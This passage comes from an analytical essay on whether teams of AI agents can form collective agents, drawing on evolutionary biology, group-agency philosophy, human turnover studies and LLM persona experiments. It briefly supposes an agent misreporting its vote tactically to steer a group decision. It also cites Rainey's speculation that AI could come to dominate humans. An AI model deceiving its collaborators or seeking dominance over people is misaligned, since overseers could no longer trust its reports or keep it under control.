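They also face different problems. Relatives already have similar genetic interests, but partners of different kinds can succeed or fail separately. A bacterium that can leave its host and infect another may do well even if the first host dies. If it can pass only to the host's offspring, its success depends on the host's. Biologists call this vertical transmission, and it seems to be important in egalitarian transitions. Hosts can also punish poor partners. For example, squid that use glowing bacteria for camouflage eliminate bacteria that do not glow.

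Ten instances of one model resemble a fraternal group, while a team of models from several companies resembles an egalitarian one. By this analogy, the mixed team has more to gain from its members' different skills, but also a greater need for something that makes them succeed or fail together. Experiments with mixed teams could test whether this holds for language models.

### Patches and timed dispersal

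Selection among groups can't easily explain how groups first acquired the ability to reproduce, because the earliest groups didn't have it. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, propose that the environment can make groups reproduce before they evolve the ability themselves. They call this ecological scaffolding.

Their model follows a population of cells through a repeated cycle:

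1. Each patch of habitat starts with one cell and a fixed supply of food.
2. The cell's descendants multiply and use up the food. Occasional mutations make some of them grow faster or slower.
3. After a fixed time, *T*, wind or water carries some cells to fresh patches. The model draws these cells at random from all the patches together, so a patch with more living cells founds more new ones.
4. Each of these cells starts a new patch on its own.

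Within a patch, two equations describe what happens:

rate of change of food = −*βxy*

rate of change of cells = (*βy* − 1)*x*

Here *x* is the quantity of cells, *y* is the fraction of food remaining, and *β* is the cells' growth rate. The −1 represents deaths, and time is measured in average cell lifetimes. The population grows as long as *βy* is greater than 1, so cells with a growth rate of 1.8 peak in number when 1/1.8, or about 56%, of the food remains. This happens at time 16.5, and afterwards deaths outnumber births.

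Fast-growing cells always beat slow-growing cells in the same patch. But they exhaust the food sooner, so a patch full of them may be nearly empty when dispersal comes. Black and colleagues ran the model 50 times for 200 rounds at each of two dispersal times. With dispersal at time 10, when the cells were still multiplying quickly, growth rates rose to 2, the maximum the researchers had set. With dispersal at time 30, growth rates fell because patches of slower cells had more survivors to send out, which outweighed the slower cells' disadvantage inside each patch.

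The environment had given the patches the three properties that natural selection needs: they differed, some founded more patches than others, and new patches resembled the patches they came from because each began with a single cell. But the patches had no adaptations of their own yet, since the cells' growth rates fully explained the result.

The researchers then added a second kind of cell, S, which ate food but could neither reproduce nor disperse. At first S cells did nothing useful, and the tendency to produce them evolved to zero. The researchers next let S cells help the others disperse. With late dispersal, the probability of producing an S cell at each division rose to about 0.08 and stayed there. The patches had evolved a simple division of labour, in which some cells helped the patch instead of reproducing. With early dispersal, this didn't happen unless the researchers allowed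 growth rates above 2.

The model depends on strong assumptions. Cells move between patches only at dispersal, all patches disperse at the same moment, and each new patch has exactly one founder. The researchers also chose the size of the benefit from S cells. If S cells amounted to just 1% of a patch's initial food supply, each of the patch's other cells counted three times as much in the choice of patches.

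An experiment with bacteria, described by Black and colleagues, gives the idea some support. Researchers grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in glass containers, where the bacteria had to alternate between forming a mat and producing cells that could found a new one. Lineages whose mats collapsed died out, and other lineages replaced them. After ten cycles, the surviving lineages were better at completing the cycle, and the most successful had evolved a simple genetic switch between the two phases.

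### Removing the scaffold

Black and colleagues say that without the scaffold the patches' Darwinian properties "would instantly disappear". The cells would mix, leaving no separate groups for selection to act on. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a trait that evolved with the help of a scaffold could outlast it.

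In their model, a cell uses one unit of food at a time and then either divides or leaves to look for an empty patch. When the food runs out, the remaining cells die and the patch refills. In the first version, each cell had a fixed probability of dividing. The best probability depended on how much food a patch held, so when the researchers changed that amount, the cells evolved towards the new best value, and the scaffold had no lasting effect.

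In the second version, the cells could sense one another. A cell divided with probability *θ* if it was alone and 1 − *θ* if other cells were present. At *θ* = 0.5, the presence of other cells made no difference. At *θ* = 1, a cell always divided if it was alone and always left if it wasn't. Perfect coordination is efficient because each departing cell uses only two units of food, so a patch with 20 units produces 10 departing cells and one with 100 units produces 50.

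Coordination was still hard to evolve in patches of 100 units. Coordination levels of about 0.41 and 1 were both stable, and fitness dipped between them to a low point near 0.66. A population that started at 0.5 fell to 0.41. In patches of 20 units, only perfect coordination was stable. The researchers moved the population to small patches for a while and then returned it to large ones. If it had passed the low point by then, it continued to full coordination and stayed there. If they returned it too soon, it fell back. After intermediate periods in small patches, the outcome depended on chance.

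Physicists and biologists call this kind of effect hysteresis, which means a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. Because of hysteresis, coordination can also spread beyond the place where it evolved. In a simulation with a range of patch sizes, coordination first appeared in patches with fewer than 39 units of food, then spread to richer patches and replaced the uncoordinated cells there.

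But Doulcier and colleagues removed only the conditions that had made coordination evolve, not the patches themselves. Their perfectly coordinated groups also had just one or two cells at any time, and the hysteresis tended to disappear in larger groups.

A team of AI agents usually has a scaffold too, such as the software that assigns its tasks and controls when each agent runs. If the agents stop coordinating as soon as a developer switches that software off, much of the team's unity came from outside. If they continue, they may have recorded their way of working in a shared log or learned it in training. Switching the software off would be a useful experiment, although it would not show that the agents had evolved anything.

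### Newcomers in a group of ten

Migration can quickly reduce relatedness. The standard illustration is the island model, introduced by the geneticist Sewall Wright. The model has a very large number of islands with *N* members each. The members are haploid, which means they have one set of genes, and they reproduce by copying themselves. In each generation, a fraction *m* of every island's members are newcomers unrelated to the residents.

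Two members of an island can be related only if neither is a newcomer, which has a probability of (1 − *m*)². If so, they have the same parent with probability 1/*N*. Otherwise they are as closely related as their parents were. Once relatedness has settled down,

*r* = (1 − *m*)² × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*]

and for small *m* the solution is roughly

*r* ≈ 1/(1 + 2*Nm*)

For islands with ten members, this gives:

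| Migration rate (*m*) | Newcomers | Relatedness (*r*) | Benefit needed for each unit of cost, by Hamilton's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | More than 1 |
| 0.01 | One every ten generations | About 0.83 | More than 1.2 |
| 0.1 | One every generation | About 0.33 | More than 3 |

Relatedness depends more on the number of newcomers than on their share of the group. An island with 100 members and a migration rate of 0.01 also receives one newcomer per generation, and its relatedness is again about 0.33.

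The last column is too simple, because relatives who stay together also compete for the same food and space. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* notes that in the simplest island model, the benefit of helping relatives nearby and the competition between them cancel exactly, so migration makes no difference to whether altruism evolves. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, found that some conditional forms of altruism can spread at realistic levels of migration. But *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that even a little migration greatly reduced division of labour in groups that had evolved by competing with one another. The effect of migration seems to depend on which kind of cooperation the group needs.

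### From biological groups to AI agents

Each of the biological conditions has a rough counterpart in the design of a multi-agent AI system.

| Condition in biology | Nearest design choice | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| High relatedness | Running every agent on the same model | Instances with the same weights can have conflicting instructions |
| Single-cell bottleneck | Starting each team from one configuration | A developer can edit the configuration at any time |
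| Suppression of competition | Permissions that stop agents from overriding one another | The developer usually imposes them, whereas bees police each other |
| Division of labour | Stable identities with specialist roles | A role is easy to reverse |
| Honest signals | Channels between agents | An agent may mislead others by mistake, with nothing to gain from it |
| Inheritance by the group | Shared memory | A log can last for years without any descendant team |
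| Low migration | Low turnover | A replacement can run on exactly the same model |

Relatedness between kin matters in biology because organisms compete to leave descendants. Most deployed AI agents don't, so instances of one model aren't necessarily good material for a new individual, even though they are more alike than the cells of a body. If Agent 4 helps Agent 7 with the payslips, this has almost no effect on how many copies of their model will be running next year. If the company tells one of them to cut costs and the other to make sure that nobody is ever underpaid, they could work against each other despite sharing every weight.

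The difference also makes some things easier for developers. Close kinship is so important in evolution because it helps keep cheats from taking over a group. Agents that do not compete for descendants may not need it, and a developer can give ten different models the same goal. Training could still bring conflict back. If a company rewarded each agent in training for the number of tasks it completed itself, the agents might learn to take the easy tasks and leave the hard ones. How the company divided the rewards would then matter more than whether the agents were copies.

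Running every agent on one model could still promote unity because, as Jørgensen and colleagues suggest, copies may be able to anticipate one another's choices, which has little to do with kinship.

The match between turnover and migration is even weaker. Suppose the payroll company replaces one of its ten agents every week with another instance of the same model. All the agents still have the same weights, so their "relatedness" stays at 1 no matter how many are replaced. This is more like a body replacing worn-out cells than an island receiving unrelated migrants. The new agent does lack the context that the old one had built up, but that is a loss of knowledge rather than relatedness, and researchers have studied it mainly in human teams.

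Suppose instead that each replacement comes from a different company. After the first replacement, 36 of the 45 pairs of agents still run on the same model, or 80%. After ten, if each replaces one of the original agents, none do. The island formula doesn't describe this process either, because residents of an island also reproduce, and their offspring restore some of the relatedness that newcomers reduce. In a team of agents, relatedness isn't restored unless the company adds more copies of the original model.

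Shared memory resembles inheritance only in some cases. A log that one team uses for five years is closer to an individual's memory than to its genes. If the company copied the log to start a second payroll team in another country, the new team would inherit something from the old one, including lessons learned on the job, which genes don't normally transmit.

A group of agents can also be highly unified without meeting these biological conditions. A mule is clearly a single animal, although it almost never has offspring. Evolution explains how its ancestors came to have integrated bodies without a designer, but developers of a multi-agent system can try to build in the integration directly. The biological conditions are therefore most useful as a list of things that might matter, and they do not establish what any particular system needs.

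### What biologists say about AI

Some biologists have asked whether AI could take part in a transition in individuality. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes transitions in which a lineage produces a new component and then incorporates it into its own reproduction, which he calls autogenic. AI is a candidate because humans made it. He points out that new lineages can arise inside existing organisms, as in the contagious facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which began as one animal's cells and now spread and evolve separately.

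Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems shape human life for a long time but do not reproduce, which he calls "persistence without descent". He thinks current language models broadly fit this description and compares their repeated retraining to the inheritance of acquired traits. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with humans much like those in egalitarian transitions. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children. In his earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagined institutions that would give each child an AI derived from those its parents had used. Only the second and third routes could produce a combined unit with descendants of its own.

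He also draws on *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Hochberg. The paper treats lasting AI systems as possible scaffolds, which could change the conditions of human evolution so that selection began to act on humans and AI together. Rainey finds their precedent, the origin of complex cells, worrying. One of the original partners gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. He suggests that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. He acknowledges that the analysis is speculative.

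Rainey and Hochberg write about units made of humans and AI, so their claims do not directly concern groups of AI agents. The closest case in Rainey's paper is a business. Businesses differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. The new business would resemble the original, and competition could favour the businesses that were best at producing such copies.

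A company could do something similar with teams of agents alone by running many teams on separate projects, reviewing them at fixed intervals, and starting new teams with the logs and roles of the most successful ones. The projects would correspond to patches and the reviews to timed dispersal. If the patch model carried over, frequent reviews would favour teams whose agents worked as fast as possible, while longer intervals could favour teams that used their shared budget sparingly and kept some agents only to support the others.

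## What studies of human groups say about shared decisions, records and turnover

Courts, companies and universities function as groups without kinship between their members. They rely on votes, files and job descriptions, which a developer can also give to AI agents. Philosophers have addressed collective agency directly by asking how such groups can have views and goals of their own. Psychologists have studied what happens to small groups when members leave, but they mostly measure performance.

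### Three agents vote on a release

An agent's beliefs have to be consistent enough to act on. Someone who believes that the shop is open, that it sells milk, and that there is nowhere to buy milk won't know whether to go out. The same is true of a group that acts as one, but majority voting can leave it with inconsistent beliefs even if every member's own beliefs are consistent.

Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a change to the payroll software. They all accept the rule that they should release the change if and only if the tests pass and the change is authorised. Then they vote.

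| | The tests pass | The change is authorised | Ship it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the rule correctly, but the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars, who noticed it in courts with several judges, call it the doctrinal paradox.

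If each agent judged each premise by tossing a fair coin, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of verdicts (about 9%) would produce the contradiction. It requires disagreement, so three instances of one model that always gave the same verdicts would never produce it. A team of mixed models may therefore need a good decision procedure more than a team of copies does.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. When the questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

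- accept any consistent set of views that the members might hold
- give every member the same weight
- settle each question by the same method, using only the members' votes on that question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group verdicts

List and Pettit compare the result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

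A group therefore has to give something up. If a lead agent decides everything, the verdicts will be consistent, but the other agents' votes will not count. Requiring unanimity also prevents contradictions, but in this case it leaves the group with no verdict on any of the three questions. The usual solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The group then decides that the tests pass and the change is authorised, so the change should ship.

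The cost is that the group overrules two of its three members on the question that matters most. With one more premise, it can overrule all of them. Suppose the rule also requires a backup, and each agent doubts a different condition:

| | The tests pass | The change is authorised | A backup exists | Ship it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
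| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group ships the change even though every agent thinks it shouldn't. Anyone who asked each agent separately whether to ship it would mispredict the group's decision. This is a simple, fully transparent case of a group holding an attitude that none of its members holds, though the attitude is a judgement rather than a goal. It can happen without hidden communication or bad intentions.

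Voting on the premises also gives members a reason to misreport their views. In the first example, Agent 2 believes the tests pass but opposes shipping. If it falsely votes that the tests fail, the majority on that premise flips and the change does not ship. Voting only on the conclusion removes this incentive but leaves the group without agreed reasons to apply to the next release.

Most groups also vote at different times, so their consistency over time depends on records as well as on the voting rule. The three agents might vote on the tests on Monday, the authorisation on Tuesday, and the release on Wednesday. Wednesday's vote would contradict the earlier ones, and without a log nobody would notice. A log would let the agents see that they had already committed themselves to shipping, and they could then either ship or reopen an earlier question.

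The order of the votes also matters. If the agents had first voted against shipping and then accepted that the tests pass, the same log would commit them to denying that the change was authorised, even though two of the three believe it was. The same members can form quite different collective agents under different procedures, as in the simulated countries that voted on pollution.

### Groups as agents in their own right

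*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent: having states that represent how things are, having states that represent how it would like them to be, and being able to act on both. A payroll team might meet these conditions with a log of known faults, an agreed list of priorities, and permission to change the software.

His argument that some groups really are agents starts from how social scientists explain them. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations model states as rational players. If social scientists cannot explain what these groups do without treating them as agents, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe they are agents, much as we believe in gravity because physicists need it in their explanations. The pedestrians on a street fail this test because treating them as a single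 agent does not make anything about them easier to explain.

Cooperation alone also doesn't make a group an agent. List says that when workers strike or villagers provide something for common use, the agents are still the individuals. But the members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as we still have to treat the group as one agent to explain its overall behaviour.

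List's account is slightly stricter than the behavioural definition of a collective agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, successful prediction is only good evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference would matter for a system that looked goal-directed from outside but had nothing inside that worked as a belief or a goal. An observer of a multi-agent system would begin by collecting the same evidence on either view.

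List also suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" rather than electronic hardware. A company, for example, takes in information from many sources, combines it, updates its view and acts. On this view, a team of AI agents would be a hybrid, because its members are electronic but their arrangement is social. List notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have usually paid more attention to how the agents interact than to whether the whole system is an agent.

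If a group can reach decisions that no member supports, it may be hard to find anyone to blame for them. List's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List argues that companies can themselves be responsible if they can make moral judgements, have the relevant information and control their choices. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, could be held responsible in the same way. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

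### How a group outlives its members

If a group's attitudes come from a procedure applied to its members' votes, the group does not need any particular member. When members change, the group must keep its rules for turning votes into decisions, its records of what it has already decided, and its roles, which determine who may vote, who may act for the group, and who takes over when someone leaves.

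Suppose the company replaces all three payroll agents on Tuesday night. Their successors read in the log that the tests pass, that the change is authorised, and that the team ships when both conditions are met. They ship on Wednesday. A newcomer who interviewed the old agents instead of reading the log would have misunderstood the group's position, because two of them privately opposed shipping.

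A record only has this effect if newcomers treat it as binding, and many committees keep minutes that nobody follows. Researchers could test this in a team of AI agents by giving one set of replacements a log containing a commitment they would not have made themselves, and another set the same log without that commitment. If both sets behave alike, the log is not making replacements follow the group's earlier decisions.

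### Interlocking intentions

Other philosophers explain group action without treating the group as an agent in its own right. On Michael Bratman's account, two people who paint a house together share an intention because their individual intentions interlock. Each intends that they paint the house, partly through the other's intention and with plans that fit together, and both know this.

Kirk Ludwig also applies a reductive approach to institutions. In his view, "the team shipped a change" means that several agents each contributed in the right way to shipping it. A spokesperson can act for a company because other people accept the rules that give them that role.

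On the reductive view, continuity depends on what the current members intend and expect. If Agent 2 leaves, the shared intention has a gap until the replacement agent forms a suitable intention and the others adjust to it. If all three leave at once, the old shared intention ends. Their successors may form a new one with the same content after reading the log, but the log alone doesn't preserve the old one. Ludwig can still allow an institution to survive a complete change of members, because successors can take up roles that people continue to recognise.

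Both views can therefore explain why a company lasts for a century, so a successful handover can't show which is right. But they point to different kinds of failure. On the account based on rules and records, one would look for a lost file or an unclear procedure. On the reductive account, a group could keep every file and still have trouble because the remaining members and the newcomer expect different things of each other.

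Agent 2's false vote about the tests also supports the reductive side. The group's official view is that the tests fail because one member voted tactically, not because of any evidence the group had. Treating the group as a single agent would hide this. List could reply that the group description only needs to explain the group's overall behaviour, and that groups often remain quite predictable from outside even when their members manoeuvre. This reply is stronger when there is less manoeuvring, so the group description will leave out less if AI agents mostly report what they believe.

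### Knowing who knows what

The psychological experiments concern a more ordinary kind of unity, which Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. In a couple, for example, one person may remember the birthdays while the other knows how to fix the boiler, and each knows what to ask the other. Argote and Ren (2012) summarise transactive memory as knowledge of "who knows what".

Wegner compared such groups to linked computers and identified three processes. Members keep a directory of who knows what, pass new information to the right person, and plan how to find information when they need it. In a payroll team, the agents might learn that Agent 4 understands the tax tables, send it any news about tax, and ask it before changing a payslip.

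Transactive memory lets members of a group know different things and still use one another's knowledge, whereas a shared project log gives every reader the same information. Transactive memory is direct evidence that a group is integrated, but not that the group has its own goal.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained together kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups.

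The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues concluded from videotapes that transactive memory accounted for most of the advantage. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that training together helped, because the researchers assigned the training but only observed how each group organised its knowledge.

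*The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016) describes two later results that help explain what the members had learned. People who trained in one group and then moved to another lost the benefit, so they had not simply become better at teamwork in general. But groups of strangers could also develop an effective transactive memory if someone told them about each other's skills. A directory of members' skills can therefore replace at least some shared experience, so a written one may also help AI agents.

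### Replacing one member

If a group's ability depends on knowledge of particular people, turnover should damage it. Linda Argote and three co-authors tested this in 1995 with groups of three that folded paper into origami figures over six periods. In some groups, a newcomer replaced one member after each period. These groups still learned, but more slowly than the stable groups, which produced more and widened their lead as they gained experience.

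In *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) found that groups whose membership changed partially did worse than both groups that stayed intact and groups with entirely new combinations of members. In the partially changed groups, the remaining members kept using the original group's division of knowledge, which no longer suited the people present. According to Kush's summary, they assumed that the newcomer would play the departed member's part.

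In a supplementary study, the inefficiency disappeared when the researchers told the remaining members to reflect, before starting the task, on what the group collectively knew. This fits the reductive account fairly well, since the harm came from the members' outdated expectations of one another. But it also suggests that a group can keep following an old structure after it has stopped being useful, a form of persistence we would expect on an account based on rules and records.

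The effect of turnover also depends on which members can communicate with each other. Argote, Aven and Kush studied 109 groups of four in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (2018). Members sat in separate rooms and built a small program to collect and filter news articles. Each had special information about a different part of the program. In "fully connected" groups, everyone could message everyone else. In "hub-and-spoke" groups, three members could message only the fourth, who could message all three.

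After the groups had practised for 30 minutes, the researchers replaced one member in some of them. The newcomer had received the same training and special information as the person who left, but had not practised with the group. The groups then had another 30 minutes for the programming task and five minutes to propose new features.

| Outcome | Effect of a replacement in fully connected groups | Effect of a replacement in hub-and-spoke groups |
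|---|---|---|
| Programming errors | 0.72 more | 1.59 fewer |
| New features that were novel and feasible | 1.28 fewer | 1.36 more |
| Score for transactive memory | Fell from 55.1 to 52.4 | Rose from 50.9 to 52.9 |

The effects on errors and features are estimates from statistical models. For comparison, the average group made 2.04 errors and proposed 4.39 features. The difference between the two types of network was statistically significant for all three outcomes, but the separate effects are less certain. The estimated 0.72 extra errors in the fully connected groups were smaller than the estimate's standard error, so chance could easily explain them.

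Argote and colleagues think the fully connected groups had tailored their way of working to their original members, which made that way of working hard for a newcomer to understand. In the hub-and-spoke groups, the arrangement was obvious and did not depend on who was in it. Their members also sent more messages to newcomers. It mattered little who the hub was, since Kush reports few differences between replacing the central member and replacing another member. This result differs from that of the simulated country whose random dictator kept changing, but each of those dictators had different preferences, while these participants were all trying to build the same program.

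All four members could also see and edit the program at any time, so the hub-and-spoke groups still had a shared environment as a second channel. Because the experiment restricted only messages, it cannot show how a group would cope if its members could communicate only through the hub.

Kush ran a separate experiment in which 68 groups of three built electrical circuits. Turnover hurt groups with strong transactive memory less than groups with weak transactive memory. He had expected the opposite, because members of the strong groups relied on one another more. The weak groups could avoid the damage by changing who did what. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that a temporary guest or a change in attendance could improve performance, but only on a task that involved reflection. Turnover seems more likely to help when a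 group needs new ideas than when it needs a practised routine.

### Newcomers with a complete record

The theorem about voting applies to AI agents without adjustment because it concerns the logic of combining verdicts, regardless of who gives them. The experiments are harder to apply because a developer can copy an AI agent's entire context to its replacement, while a human newcomer can't absorb a predecessor's memory.

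If the replacement also runs on the same model and has the same tools, it starts almost exactly where its predecessor stopped. The half hour of practice that newcomers missed in Argote's experiment would be more text for it to read, and the other agents would have nothing to adjust to. This would hardly be turnover in the sense that these experiments studied, so human turnover results are a poor guide to a team that replaces its agents this way.

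Many replacements will be less perfect. An agent can read only a limited amount at once, so a developer may give it a summary that omits a detail needed later. A different model may draw different conclusions from the same notes. Some of the losses that human groups suffer when members are replaced could then occur, and experiments that replace AI agents are needed to measure them.

Of the problems seen in human groups, an outdated record of who can do what is probably the one that applies most directly to AI agents. Suppose the log lists Agent 4 as the tax specialist, and the company replaces Agent 4 with a model that is worse at tax but better at testing. If the log is copied unchanged, the other agents may keep sending it tax questions and never ask it to test anything. A developer can easily apply the remedy from the 2007 study by telling the agents to review who can do what before they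 resume work.

The advantage of the hub-and-spoke groups may be smaller in teams of AI agents. It came partly from newcomers understanding the arrangement at once, and a developer can explain even a complicated arrangement in an agent's instructions. A hub could still help if the instructions are out of date or the team has developed unwritten habits.

Some causes found in human groups may have no counterpart in AI systems. Kush cites research suggesting that people who feel part of a group are more willing to rely on their colleagues. People also forget things over a week and need practice to become skilled. A deployed agent whose weights stay fixed can improve at its job only through what it reads and the tools it has. Instances of one model have the same underlying skills, so a directory of ten instances mostly needs to list what each has read.

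Copying also removes the benefits of turnover, because a newcomer with the same weights and its predecessor's whole context brings no fresh perspective. A company that wants new ideas might withhold part of the record from the newcomer or use a different model. If the company gives all ten agents the complete record, they no longer need to know who knows what, but each agent has to read everything.

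## Experiments on stable identities and roles

A developer can give AI agents stable identities and roles by adding a few lines to their instructions. An agent might get a persona (a character with a name, a background and habits), a role such as planner or reviewer, a lasting name that can acquire a reputation, or a label that marks it as part of a team. Researchers have varied all four in groups of language-model agents. Most of these experiments measure performance or cooperation, but one is an attempt to measure directly whether a group is more than a collection of individuals.

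### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50 and saw only its own past guesses and the feedback to the group. It was not told how many agents were playing.

In all three conditions, Riedl advised the agents to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range the feedback leaves open. This works well for one player but badly for ten identical ones. The "plain" groups received only this advice. In the "persona" groups, each agent also received one of 20 characters, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, Riedl gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about other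 minds theory of mind.

Although success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, the groups' internal organisation did:

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between members | Least | More | Most |
| Stability of the group | Indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.976) | Indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.858) | Above zero (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
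| Extra information from a third agent | Slightly above zero (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |

Stability here is the triplet measure I₃ divided by the uncertainty in the group's next error. If stability is zero, knowing what three members are doing now does not help predict the group's next error.

Personas made the agents differ in lasting ways. Some consistently guessed above an equal share of the target and others below it, or they differed in how quickly they changed their guesses. Some agents drew on their character's past in their written reasoning, and one compared the game to herding cattle. But the groups with personas were no more stable than those without.

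Only the third condition produced stability, which came from each agent aligning itself with the feedback to the whole group. People in an audience clap in time in much the same way, by following the overall beat without watching anyone in particular. The stability did not depend on any special arrangement among three agents, since a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already revealed.

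Riedl also tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did on its own, but groups with more of both did better. The interaction had a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014), so each additional unit of redundancy increased the odds multiplier for synergy by about 27%. Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps the agents aligned on the target while synergy makes their contributions complementary. This is plausible, but he did not assign groups their levels of synergy or redundancy, so something else could explain the association.

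He then estimated that the theory-of-mind instruction improved performance by 0.034 through increased synergy, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). He calls this effect significant in an appendix, but the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect is also hard to reconcile with the low share of theory-of-mind groups that had significant pairwise synergy, although that share comes from whole games instead of the first ten rounds.

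### A member's identity and a group's identity

A stable identity for each member is different from a stable identity for the group. Agent 4 on the payroll team has a stable identity if it behaves in recognisably the same way from week to week, while the team has one if it keeps pursuing the same thing in much the same way, whichever agent does the work. The members of Riedl's persona groups had stable identities, but the groups themselves did not.

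His results for four other models, with 100 groups per condition, show that the two can diverge even further. Each cell gives the figures for the plain, persona, and theory-of-mind conditions, in that order.

| Model | Groups that succeeded | Groups with measurably distinct members |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
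| Qwen3 | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, nearly always produced groups with distinct members, but those groups nearly always failed. They kept overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Ten agents can be recognisably different, some cautious and others bold, and still all lower their guesses when the total is too high.

Personas seemed to help Gemini and Qwen3, whose success rates rose by 15 and 20 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Personas may have helped by making otherwise identical agents behave differently. The content of the personas hardly seemed to matter. With GPT-4.1, Riedl found no significant effect on performance or synergy from any particular persona or from the diversity of a group's personas.

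The theory-of-mind instruction had less consistent effects. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, and Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. Qwen3 groups won more than half their games despite showing no significant information in the three-agent test, while Llama 3.1 8B groups passed the test but mostly lost. For models other than GPT-4.1, Riedl reports this test only with all three conditions combined, so the results can't confirm that the instruction stabilises their groups.

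### Can a prompt create a collective?

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". The prompts probably caused the differences between the GPT-4.1 groups, but it is less clear whether they created a collective.

The plain groups were not strictly aggregates, since shared feedback connected their members and Riedl found synergy in them. Agents in the third condition were also told to complement one another, so they may have coordinated partly because they were following instructions. No condition included the theory-of-mind instruction without personas, so it is unclear whether personas contributed to the stability.

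The synergy results also depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, the theory-of-mind groups showed no significant synergy after he removed steady trends over time (p = 0.991). But when he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that followed binary search without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). He considers the second comparison stricter. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge more generally that claims about synergy hold only relative to the chosen parts, outcome, timescale and measure.

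Such choices matter more when samples are small. A game ended as soon as the group hit the target, and about 23% of games finished before the tenth round. The models are also old, and newer ones might think about their partners without being told to.

A researcher could test collective agency most directly by intervening halfway through a game. Changing the hidden target would show whether the group adjusts as a single agent seeking the new target would. Swapping two agents' personas would show whether the group's behaviour depends on which member plays which character. Until someone runs tests like these, Riedl's results are better evidence of integration than of a collective agent.

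### Roles as work and as authority

Roles are a more common way of distinguishing agents than personas. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard set of roles on competition mathematics and science problems. A Planner broke the problem into steps, an Executor carried them out, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer to an evaluator that knew the solution. If the answer was wrong, the evaluator gave a hint and the team could try again. In the comparison teams, all three agents received the same short prompt telling them to work on the problem together. All three agents in every team ran on the same model.

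Removing the roles largely ended the division of labour, partly because the shared prompt asked every agent for its best answer. But the teams without roles were no less accurate in their first answers, and they recovered from wrong first answers more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

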